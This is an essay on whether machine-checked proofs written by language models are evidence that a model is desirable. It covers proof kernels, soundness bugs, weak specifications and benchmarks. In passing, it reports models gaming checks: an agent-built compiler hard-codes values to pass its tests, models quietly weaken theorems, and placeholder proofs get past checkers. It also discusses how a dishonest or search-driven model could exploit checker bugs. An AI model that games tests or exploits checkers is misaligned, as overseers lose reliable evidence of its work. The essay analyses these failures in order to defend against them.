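# Machine-checked correctness proofs as evidence that a trained model is desirable

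## The question, and the five steps from an accepted proof to a desirable model

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise written statement requires, and using software to check the proof. For decades it was rare because it took so much work. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's account of trying the newest tools, reports that the engineers of seL4, a small operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. Large language models have reduced this work, and can now write a program together with a proof that it is correct. This task is called verified code generation, or vericoding, a term coined by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025).

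The proving half of the job has advanced especially fast. When VeriContest, a set of 1,007 programming problems, was published in May 2026, the best model tested produced an accepted proof for 13.95% of the problems at the first attempt. By October Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems they derived from those problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per proof. The two results are not directly comparable, because Serbanuta and colleagues built their own verifier, moved the task into a different proof language and allowed up to forty official checks per theorem. They also gave the model the programs and the statements of what the programs should do, so it wrote only the proofs.

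Success at this rate may lead people to conclude something about the model as well as its programs. Is an accepted proof enough to call a model desirable? Is one necessary? What further evidence do high scores on collections of such tasks provide?

### One accepted proof

*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small running example in which someone wants a program that returns the largest number in a non-empty list of whole numbers. A model replies with a few lines of code and a proof. A proof checker reads both and accepts the proof.

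The checker works from a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. As *AuXSpec* (2026) describes it, a specification has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which characterises the correct outputs. Here the precondition is that the list xs is not empty. The postcondition makes two demands on the returned number m:

m ∈ xs, and z ≤ m for every z ∈ xs.

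The specification needs both requirements. A program could return a number larger than anything in the list if m did not have to belong to it, or could return any member if m did not have to be at least as large as every member.

The proof has the same structure as the program. Suppose that for a list of one number the program returns that number, and that for a longer list it first finds the largest number t in everything after the first entry x, then returns the greater of x and t. For a one-number list, the result meets both requirements. For a longer list, assume that t meets them for the list without x. If x ≥ t, the program returns x, which belongs to the list and is at least as large as t, and therefore at least as large as every other entry. If t > x, the program returns t, which belongs to the list, is at least as large as every entry after x, and exceeds x. By induction, both requirements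 hold for lists of every length, including lists that nobody will ever test.

A certificate is an argument like this one written out so that a program can check it mechanically, without trusting whoever produced it. Li and colleagues write the specification as a pair σ = (P, Q), precondition and postcondition, with π for the program and κ for the certificate. A task counts as solved when the verifier accepts the triple (σ, π, κ), and acceptance is supposed to establish that

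for every input x that satisfies P, π terminates on x and its output satisfies Q.

The proof checker is the program that accepts or rejects a proof, and the kernel is its small central part. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) argues for a kernel of a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit completely. He has a stake in this as the chief architect of Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, but his reasoning is sound. The model that found the proof doesn't have to be trusted, because the proof gets the same check however careful the model was.

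Intent is what the person who requested a program wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. A specification is an attempt to express that intent in a formal language, and the attempt can fail. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another expects [1, 3, 4], which drops the repeated number entirely. Each reading has its own specification, and a model could prove a program correct against either.

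Strictly, an accepted proof shows only that the model once produced, for one specification, a program and a certificate that passed. The certificate doesn't show how the model got there or how many drafts it took. Of the 1,325 proofs that Serbanuta and colleagues collected, 944 passed at the first official check and the rest took up to seven. Between checks, the model could run Lean on scratch copies any number of times.

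The exercise can be repeated over a benchmark such as VeriContest, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score summarises many acceptances in a single number. Whether that number measures the property people take it to measure is a separate question, which psychologists call construct validity.

### What "desirable" demands

A desirable model is safe, and good at the task its developers made it for, across the situations in which people will use it. The standard comes from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. His 2021 essay *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* proposes that developers set out a "training story", an account of how they expect training to go and what sort of model they expect at the end. The story has a training goal, which describes the hoped-for model, including how it should work inside. It also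 has a training rationale, the reasons for expecting training to produce a model that fits the description. Hubinger's test of a training goal G is whether it is desirable in this sense:

for every model M, if M meets G, then M is safe and M does the task well.

The goal requires every model that fits the description to be safe, so a single unsafe one means the goal is not met. To meet it, developers have to describe the model narrowly enough to exclude all unsafe models, including those they have not thought of.

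This is also why the goal covers how the model works and not only its outputs. In Hubinger's example of a classifier that picks out pictures of cats, the training goal is a model that uses rules of thumb like those of human vision, not an agent that values classifying cats as an end in itself. The two could give identical labels on the training pictures, so a goal of "labels these pictures correctly" would admit both. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call the general problem goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that leads to good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. They stress that this can happen even when the designers' specification is correct.

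Once the mechanism is described, someone must find out whether the trained network fits the description. In the cat example it apparently does not fit very well, because image classifiers depart from human rules of thumb. Hubinger also concedes that training stories leave out one route to confidence, which involves no account of the model's mechanism. A proof that covered everything a model could ever do would be the purest example, but the maximum-of-a-list proof is not that kind of proof.

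Suppose a developer adopted "writes programs with accepted proofs" as the whole training goal. Many excellent models would meet it, but so would a model that writes a correct proof for every program and gives false answers to medical questions, because a proof about a list function has no bearing on medicine. The goal is therefore not desirable by Hubinger's test. Accepted proofs can still be useful evidence that a model is desirable, even though they don't guarantee it.

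### Sufficient, necessary, and evidence

An accepted proof would be sufficient for desirability if every model that produced one were desirable, and necessary if every desirable model could produce one. People easily confuse these claims, but they have different counterexamples. The model with the bad medical answers shows that an accepted proof is not sufficient. A model that translates novels well but has never written code may show that a proof is not necessary, since it could be desirable without having a proof to offer.

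Evidence comes in degrees, and the likelihood ratio measures them. It is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Let D be the claim that the model is desirable and E the observation of an accepted proof. Then

likelihood ratio = P(E | D) / P(E | not D),

where P(E | D) is the probability of seeing the proof given that the model is desirable. Multiply the odds on D before the observation by this ratio and the result is the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they stood, however hard the theorem was.

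Sufficiency and necessity are the extremes of this scale. If the proof is sufficient, undesirable models never produce one, so P(E | not D) is zero and the ratio has no upper limit. If it is necessary, every desirable model produces one, so P(E | D) is 1 and a model that fails to do so is not desirable. Practical cases fall between these extremes, where P(E | not D) matters as much as P(E | D). Serbanuta and colleagues found that four models from two companies proved all ten theorems in a sample at every setting of reasoning effort, though they acknowledge that the sample is small. The more common this skill is among capable models, the less it can distinguish the desirable ones from the others.

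### What the theorem is about

"Proving an AI system correct" can mean proving a theorem about any of three objects, and a theorem about one does not apply to the others.

The object in the list example is a program that the model wrote. The theorem about that program would still be true if the model were deleted.

A theorem can instead be about the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. It might state that no small change to a given picture alters its label, or it might give an accuracy bound, a proved minimum for the share of inputs from a stated distribution that the model handles correctly. Nothing in principle prevents such a proof, since the network is a mathematical function. In practice, though, the induction above worked because parts of the program matched parts of the argument. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*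 (2021) points out that machine learning systems have learned weights in place of explicit human instructions and lack the modularity of ordinary software. A prover therefore has much less structure to use.

The remaining object is the effect of a deployed system on its surroundings, such as patients, power grids or bank accounts. A theorem about these effects needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change those surroundings. Strictly, the theorem is about this description, so it applies to the real surroundings only as far as the description is accurate.

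### The five steps

It takes five steps to get from an accepted proof about a program to the conclusion that the model that wrote the program is desirable, and people who draw this conclusion usually don't list them.

1. *The checker accepted the proof, so the theorem holds.* This fails if the kernel has a bug, or if the model got past the checker with a placeholder for a missing proof, a trick that Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for.
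2. *The theorem holds, so the running program meets the specification.* This fails if there is a fault in the trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to mean what it says (kernel, compiler, runtime and hardware): kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes a memory error in Lean's own runtime, underneath a proved compression library.
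3. *The program meets the specification, and the specification matches the intent.* This fails if the specification is too weak, as in an example from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, where the formal version of "return the maximum" admits any non-negative number and a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes.
4. *The proved programs are right, so the model acts as intended elsewhere.* This fails if the model behaves differently on work that no checker examines, which goal misgeneralisation gives some reason to expect.
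5. *The model acts as intended, and what people intended is good.* This fails if they wanted something harmful, or if they disagree: de Moura observes that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values, and asks who decides what "correct" means.

The argument needs all five steps, so it is only as strong as the weakest, and more work on an already solid step adds almost nothing. The steps also call for different kinds of work. Programmers can keep hardening checkers and runtimes, but that will not reveal whether a specification matches the intent, which, as Lahiri argues, only the user can judge. Whether correct programs tell us anything about the model's conduct elsewhere depends on how trained networks generalise, and the last step belongs to ethics and politics. A failure at any step removes support for the conclusion but does not show that the model is bad. For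 example, when Bursuc and colleagues inspected successful solutions by hand, they found models giving trivial answers to weak specifications, but those answers did satisfy the specifications the models were given.

The weak points of the argument depend on what the theorem is about. A proof about the weights removes much of the need to infer the model's conduct elsewhere from proved programs, because the proof is about the model itself. The specification becomes the difficulty. Two short conditions define the largest number in a list, but nobody has a comparable formula for a helpful answer, or even for a cat. With a proof about effects, the specification can describe the harm directly, but the argument must also assume that the world model is true, which the list example didn't require.

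## What a proof checker's acceptance establishes

Steps 1 and 2 lead from an accepted proof to a running program that does what the theorem describes. They are probably the most solid part of the argument, because checking a proof takes far less skill than finding one.

### How a small proof gets checked

In his slides, de Moura defines list reversal with two equations:

```
reverse []        = []
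reverse (x :: xs) = reverse xs ++ [x]
```

Here [] is the empty list, x :: xs is the list that starts with x and continues with xs, and ++ joins two lists. To reverse a list, the program reverses everything after the first entry and then puts that entry at the end. Suppose someone wants to prove that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order:

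reverse (xs ++ ys) = reverse ys ++ reverse xs.

There is no precondition, since any two lists will do, and the equation serves as the postcondition. The proof goes by induction on the length of the first list. If that list is empty, both sides come to reverse ys. Otherwise it has the form x :: xs, and the prover may assume that the equation already holds for the shorter list xs:

```
reverse ((x :: xs) ++ ys)
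  = reverse (x :: (xs ++ ys))            definition of ++
  = reverse (xs ++ ys) ++ [x]            definition of reverse
  = (reverse ys ++ reverse xs) ++ [x]    assumption for xs
  = reverse ys ++ (reverse xs ++ [x])    brackets don't matter for ++
  = reverse ys ++ reverse (x :: xs)      definition of reverse
```

The right-hand column names the rule behind each line, so a machine can check the proof. The checker only has to match symbols to confirm that the rule turns the previous line into the current one. It also confirms that the induction has both cases, so it rejects a proof that leaves out the empty list.

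Nobody writes real proofs out this fully. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that Lean divides the work in two. A large front end called the elaborator expands the author's shortcuts into a minimal logical language, and a small kernel checks the result. Because the kernel checks everything, the elaborator's proof-finding tools need no more trust than the model does. But the kernel can't detect a poor choice of theorem. For example, a function that always returned the empty list would also satisfy the equation above.

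### All inputs, or the inputs someone tried

Those few lines cover every pair of lists, while a test suite covers only the inputs it runs. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte inputs, so a hundred million tests would cover a little over 2% of them and almost none of the longer inputs.

A program can be fitted to any fixed set of tests, however well chosen. De Moura cites a C compiler written by Anthropic's agents, which hard-codes values to pass its test suite. He adds that nobody can game a proof, but this is true only if the theorem is fixed and the checker is sound.

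Tests do have one advantage. They exercise the compiled program on a physical machine, whereas the proof concerns the program as a mathematical object.

### Proof-carrying code

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula worked out what becomes possible when proofs take little compute to check. He wanted a computer to be able to run a stranger's program at full speed, without the risk that the program would read or overwrite memory it has no right to access.

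In Necula's scheme, the recipient of the code (the consumer) publishes a safety policy, and the producer sends machine code with a proof attached. The consumer's own software reads the code and derives a formula that must be true if the code obeys the policy. The consumer's checker then tests whether the attached proof establishes that formula. If it does, the consumer runs the code without further monitoring.

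The consumer itself derives the formula that must be proved, so a dishonest producer can't substitute an easier one. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy and is safe to run. The consumer therefore doesn't need a signature or any trust in the producer, and a successful check gives little information about the producer.

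The same reasoning applies if a language model takes the stranger's place. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is a compiler researcher's account of using Claude Opus 4.6 to produce a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The essay proposes that if a verified compiler translates the program, users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. It also warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Lean's developers handle this problem much as Necula did. The consumer keeps the theorem in a separate file, and a tool called comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that theorem.

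### The trusted base

The trusted base includes more than the specification and the checker. For step 1, the kernel must apply its rules correctly, and those rules must be consistent. The proof must not add axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof, and the software that reports the verdict must do so accurately. Step 2 adds the compiler, the runtime (the support code that manages memory and files), the operating system and the processor.

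Verifying a component can remove it from this base, but doing so takes considerable work. According to microkerneldude, a blog by a member of the seL4 team, the original seL4 proof showed that the system's C code implements its specification. The C compiler still had to be trusted. CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*.

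A fault in the base can lie outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, showed Lean displaying its blue check marks beside a few lines of nonsense presented as a proof of the theorem. The kernel's logic was sound. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up strings, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

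### lean-zip

The best test of step 2 so far is the conversion of zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude do the conversion with little human guidance. According to de Moura, Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, ran it against zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved its main properties. A faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still in progress when he wrote in February 2026. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), the work took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof.

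The main theorem covers the round trip. For every compression level and every sequence of bytes called data,

if size(data) < 1024³ bytes, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The one-gibibyte size limit is a precondition that nobody had asked for. De Moura explains that the AI needed some bound to complete the proof and chose one that was large enough. The limit is harmless for most users, but the theorem doesn't cover a two-gibibyte file. Senjak (2018), in a doctoral thesis, had already used the proof assistant Coq to prove the same round-trip property for a compressor in the format at the core of zlib. The novelty of lean-zip was that a general-purpose model did nearly all the work.

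kirancodes then attacked the library with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent in charge wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran sixteen fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 further files modelled on zlib's past vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory error in the library's own Lean code.

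It did find two faults that the proofs did not cover. One was in the module that reads ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. The module used a size written in the file's header without checking it, and could exhaust the machine's memory. The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, where a C++ routine could reserve too little memory for an array. Every Lean program that handles byte arrays relied on that routine. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) fixed the fault on 14 April and added checks so that similar mistakes elsewhere would cause a crash instead of corrupting memory.

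kirancodes takes the result to show that verification works where people apply it. The evidence for that is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The fuzzers were looking for memory errors, and the theorem is about getting the original data back. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, proved or not, and the unverified archive module had none in its Lean code either. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the language. An older comparison that kirancodes cites is a better test. In 2011 Yang and colleagues generated random C programs to find compilers that translated them wrongly, and found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation passes, though they did find some in its unproved front end. There the testers were looking for violations of the very property that the proof covered.

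### The kernel bugs of July 2026

The lean-zip faults concern step 2. Three months later, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that concern step 1 within a week. Both were soundness bugs in the kernel, meaning bugs that allow a checker to accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to make any statement provable, including the correctness of any program, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

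Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the fix came out on 22 July. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) says the bug posed no new danger because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. People who checked suspect proofs with comparator, as the FRO recommends, were safe.

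They were not safe from the other bug. The Collatz conjecture says that you will always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. De Moura's account, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could be exploited even against comparator.

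The false disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Kumar's proof got through because of a bug in an old copy of nanoda, unrelated to the kernel's bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

These details affect how much protection another checker adds. Suppose each of two checkers would wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand. If their faults are unrelated, only one false proof in a million gets past both. But this calculation applies to honest mistakes, which hit a checker's faults only by chance. Someone who knows of a fault in each checker can build a single proof that exploits both, and a model that searches for any output the checkers accept might do the same without being told to.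 Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked. He also thinks strong models are why people suddenly found so many bugs in 2026, after years with very few.

So the bugs have little effect on proofs written in good faith, which would hardly ever trigger them. But they undermine Necula's promise that the consumer can ignore who the producer is. While the bugs were unfixed, that promise did not hold against a sufficiently capable and dishonest producer, which is the case it was meant for.

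Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), released on 10 August, lists three further soundness fixes, one of them for a bug that affected comparator users, and several changes that harden the kernel against faults nobody has yet found. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post prompted by the Collatz affair, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

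### Checking the checkers

In addition to the fixes, the developers encouraged others to write checkers, and by December Breitner had counted 36 in a public collection. He thinks the real remedy is verified checkers, which come with a proof that they never accept a false theorem. He wrote one called con-leche.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture bearing on the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude's help, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. The community had checked that the formal statement was the right one, that the files compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. To check validity, volunteers ran several checkers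 on an exported copy containing only data, so that no malicious code in the original could interfere.

Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also reported that Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and that con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche correctly gave no verdict, because the proof used a construction it didn't support.

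A verified checker still requires trust. Con-leche's guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Con-leche is also built with Lean, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which is a reason to keep using checkers written in other languages alongside it. Few people will take this much care with an ordinary program, and a single run of the standard kernel on a proof from an unknown source is weaker evidence than the Riemann proof had.

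### An old dispute

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of such checks long before any of these tools existed. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) denied that proofs could do for software what they do for mathematics. It argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which brings errors to light. Proofs about programs, it said, are too long, shallow and dull for anyone to read and discuss in this way, so a programmer would have no good reason to believe a machine that reported a program as "verified". The paper added that real software changes constantly, and that the step from what people want to a formal statement can't itself be formal.

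Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, called an earlier version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Leslie Lamport, who worked on proofs about concurrent programs, objected in a letter that elections don't settle whether a theorem follows from its axioms. Lamport was right about what makes a theorem true, but his objection didn't address the question De Millo and his co-authors were asking, which was why anyone should believe that a particular long proof is free of mistakes.

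The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that proof could never guarantee how a program would perform. He agreed that proofs about algorithms can be conclusive, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. Deduction can establish what follows from a description of a machine, but it takes observation to establish that a particular machine fits the description. Ten specialists wrote to the journal in protest that he had attacked a claim nobody in the field made. Avra Cohn, who had worked on the proof of a microprocessor called Viper, made much the same distinction as Fetzer and pointed out that neither a physical device nor an intention can be proved correct.

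Machine checking has answered the 1979 objection about readers, because a proof no longer needs human readers to check it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports Alpöge's view that a printed version of the Riemann hypothesis proof would be far too long for anyone to check. The social process was also less reliable than De Millo and his co-authors supposed. Twelve referees spent four years on a 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and could say only that they were 99% sure. Xataka reports that the proof's author, Thomas Hales, then worked from 2003 to 2014 to have a machine check it. In Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard complained that his colleagues accept some results because senior figures vouch for them.

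The social process still exists. Experts vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people recompiled the files, and outsiders wrote competing checkers. People reading each other's work also found and fixed the Collatz bug. They now scrutinize a few thousand lines of kernel and a library of shared definitions, where every correction benefits all later proofs. That seems a much better use of attention than reading each proof.

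Two of the objections from 1979 still stand. The first is that people can have a checker's verdict without understanding the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, and that its prize requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Understanding matters less for a compression library, whose users mostly want their files back. The second objection, which matters for both the proof and the library, is that no kernel can close the gap between what people want and what they formally state.

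Fetzer's point also holds, and the lean-zip runtime fault is a clear example of it. It applies even to step 1, because a checker runs on a physical processor, which can err. But when dozens of people on different machines get the same exported file and the same verdict, a chance hardware error is no longer a plausible explanation. A deployed program's results are rarely confirmed this way, because it usually processes each input once, on one machine. Step 2 therefore needs ordinary engineering evidence, such as fuzzing results, in addition to the theorem. Much of that evidence also applies to other programs that use the same runtime and compiler.

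## Whether the specification says what was intended

Step 3 is the inference from "the program meets its specification" to "the program does what people wanted". A proof checker can't check this inference, because it takes the specification as given. Kernel bugs are rare and experts look for them, but mistakes in specifications are common, and even a one-line specification can contain one.

### Sorting a list of integers

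Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts integers. Write xs for the list that goes in and ys for the list that comes out. The obvious postcondition is that the output is in order:

ys[i] ≤ ys[j] whenever i < j.

If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets it. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no pair of entries that could be out of order. Experienced people also write incomplete specifications like this one. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on conveying intent to coding models, recommends testing general properties over a few examples. Its sample sorting test checks only whether neighbouring entries are in order, so the empty list passes. An example test, such as checking that [1, 3, 2] gives [1, 2, 3], would have caught the bad program.

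Some natural repairs also fail. If the output must be as long as the input, the program can return a list of zeros. If the output must also contain the same numbers as the input and no others, the program can turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 3]. The missing requirement is that every number occurs equally often in both lists:

count(v, ys) = count(v, xs) for every integer v.

This is the formal version of "ys is a rearrangement of xs". Together with the first condition, it determines the output completely. Suppose two lists, ys and zs, both meet the specification for the same xs. They contain the same numbers equally often, so if one is empty, both are. Otherwise each list starts with its smallest entry, because it is in order, and that entry is the same number in both. Removing it from each leaves two lists that are still in order and still have equal counts, so the argument repeats until both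 lists run out, and hence ys = zs.

The argument relies on equal integers being interchangeable. Someone who sorts customer records by age must also decide which of two forty-year-olds comes first, which the two conditions don't specify.

The specification also covers only the output. A program could go through the rearrangements of xs one at a time and stop at the first one in order. It would meet the specification and always terminate, but twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so at a billion per second it could take 77 years. Merge sort, a standard method, needs fewer than a hundred comparisons. The specification doesn't limit memory either, or what else the program does as it runs, such as sending a copy of the list to a stranger. Lean's type system rules out such side effects for an ordinary function from lists to lists, but most languages have no such protection.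 People can formalise these requirements too, for example by proving a limit on the number of comparisons, but they have to think of them first.

The round-trip property of lean-zip, that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, has a similar gap. It holds even if compress and decompress both return their input unchanged, which makes no file smaller. Adding "the output is always shorter" would make the specification impossible to meet. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, so two files would have to compress to the same result, and the program couldn't restore both. Requiring the output to follow zlib's standard format doesn't ensure compression either, because that format allows blocks of uncompressed data. People have to measure how much a compressor shrinks real files.

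### Kinds of bad specification

*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller task to separate the ways a specification can be wrong. Given an integer x, the program must return any integer y greater than x. The correct specification has no precondition and the postcondition y > x.

| Fault | Meaning | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | It admits an output that people would reject | y ≥ x | Supply a wrong output, such as y = x, and see whether the specification rejects it |
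| Too strong | It rejects an output that people would accept | y = x + 1 | Supply a right output, such as y = x + 2, and see whether the specification admits it |
| Vacuous | Every program meets it | The postcondition "true" | Try to prove that an arbitrary program meets it |
| Contradictory | No program can meet it | The postcondition "false" | Look for a permitted input for which no output would do |

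Preconditions need to be tested separately. Nair and colleagues kept the correct postcondition y > x but added the precondition x > 0. The specification still admitted every right output in their tests and rejected every wrong one, but it covered only one of the three inputs they required (−1, 0 and 1). The precondition "false" covered none of them, making the specification vacuous, yet the scores for outputs were still perfect. Finding this fault requires listing inputs that the program must handle and checking that the precondition allows them.

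Of these faults, the ones that give false assurance are specifications that are vacuous or too weak. No program can be proved to meet a contradictory specification. A postcondition that is only too strong excludes some good programs, but any program that meets it is still correct. For example, if any number greater than x would do, a program that meets a postcondition requiring x + 1 still returns a right answer. A specification that describes the wrong thing can be too weak and too strong at once. CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, has a specification for an encryption task that describes decryption.

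Faults in real specifications are harder to spot than those in the table. Another CLEVER problem asks for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. In simplified notation, where → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and", the official specification is

```
a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 × result / a = h))
```

For a triangle with base 2, the opening condition a = 0 is false, so the whole statement is true whatever the result. With height 3 the area should be 3, but Nair and colleagues point out that the specification would admit 999. The intended statement was presumably

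```
(a = 0 → result = 0) ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 × result / a = h)
```

The only difference is where the brackets go. Both versions are valid Lean, so the compiler has no reason to object.

### How well models and people write specifications

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, was among the first to score code, specifications and proofs separately. It runs the code on tests, uses Lean to check the proofs, and scores a specification by whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. A typical task has five right answers and twelve wrong ones. In May 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, succeeded at the first attempt on 61.4% of the programs, 51.0% of the specifications and 3.6% of the proofs. The conference version (Ye et al., 2026) reports 72.6%, 52.3% and 4.9% for OpenAI's o3.

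The proof scores are now out of date. By October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues had proofs for every theorem they derived from the competitive-programming problems in *VeriContest* (2026), though the model didn't have to write the specifications. Proving was by far the hardest part in 2025, but it no longer seems to be the main obstacle on problems of this size.

CLEVER tests specifications more strictly. The model must write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In 2025 the best systems completed every step for one of the 161 problems. In May 2026, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*) tried again with coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which had much more time per problem. The best agent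 completed 59.

Much of the remaining difficulty came from the benchmark. When the agents couldn't prove two specifications equivalent, they often reported that the reference was wrong and gave a counterexample. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. For another 13 problems, the English description supported more than one reasonable specification. On the 80 problems with a sound reference, Claude wrote a valid specification for 78 and proved 65 of them equivalent to the reference. The figure of 78 is less certain than the others because Claude itself judged which specifications were valid, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its work.

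Most of the human errors were slips in Lean, which affected 48 of the 80 faulty references. The most common were leaving out brackets and writing "and" where the author meant "if … then". Claude's own faulty specifications were usually well-formed but left out a requirement. A missing requirement is probably harder for a reviewer to notice, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

Claude proved programs correct against 104 of the references, but the audit had marked 34 of those problems as flawed. The figures were 33 of 105 for GPT-5.4 and 24 of 77 for Kimi, so just under a third of each agent's accepted proofs rested on a flawed problem definition. Many of those programs may still be right, since a correct program can meet a weak specification, but the proofs are poor evidence that they are.

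CLEVER may be unusually bad. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) discusses an older collection of expert-written specifications in Dafny, another language for verified programs. An earlier analysis had found 10% of them wrong, and the paper's own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. Even at that rate, we can't take step 3 for granted just because an expert wrote the specification.

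The newest models don't have a reliable score yet. Nair and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on VERINA and CLEVER in September 2026, but 357 of the 469 VERINA attempts that didn't pass showed errors in the testing software, so the pass rates don't measure the model's ability.

### Ways to catch a bad specification

One way to check a specification is to produce several descriptions of the same program and look for disagreements. Clover, a 2024 method, compares the code, its formal annotations and an English description. A verifier can check the code against the annotations. To compare the specification with the English, Zeng and colleagues describe a version in which one model translates the specification back into English and another judges whether the translation matches the original request. They also have a model write a program from the specification alone, then run that program on existing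 tests.

These consistency checks catch slips like the misplaced brackets, but they can miss a shared misunderstanding. For example, given Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list, a model might write a program and a specification that keep one copy of each number, then translate the specification as "keeps one copy of each number". A second model would probably accept that as a match for "remove duplicates". A user who wanted to remove every number that appears more than once would then get the wrong program, even though it had passed every check.

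Zeng and colleagues add a stricter test, in which the verifier must prove that the code and the specification are equivalent. Their example is a program that returns the larger of two numbers a and b, with the weak postcondition that the result is at least a. The program passes an ordinary check. The extra check takes an arbitrary number that meets the postcondition and tries to prove that it equals the program's output. For a = 3 and b = 5, the postcondition allows 3, 4 or 100, but the program returns 5, so the proof fails and shows that the postcondition is too weak. If a specification passes, a model translates it into English and the user confirms that it describes what they wanted. In the experiments, Claude 4 took the user's role.

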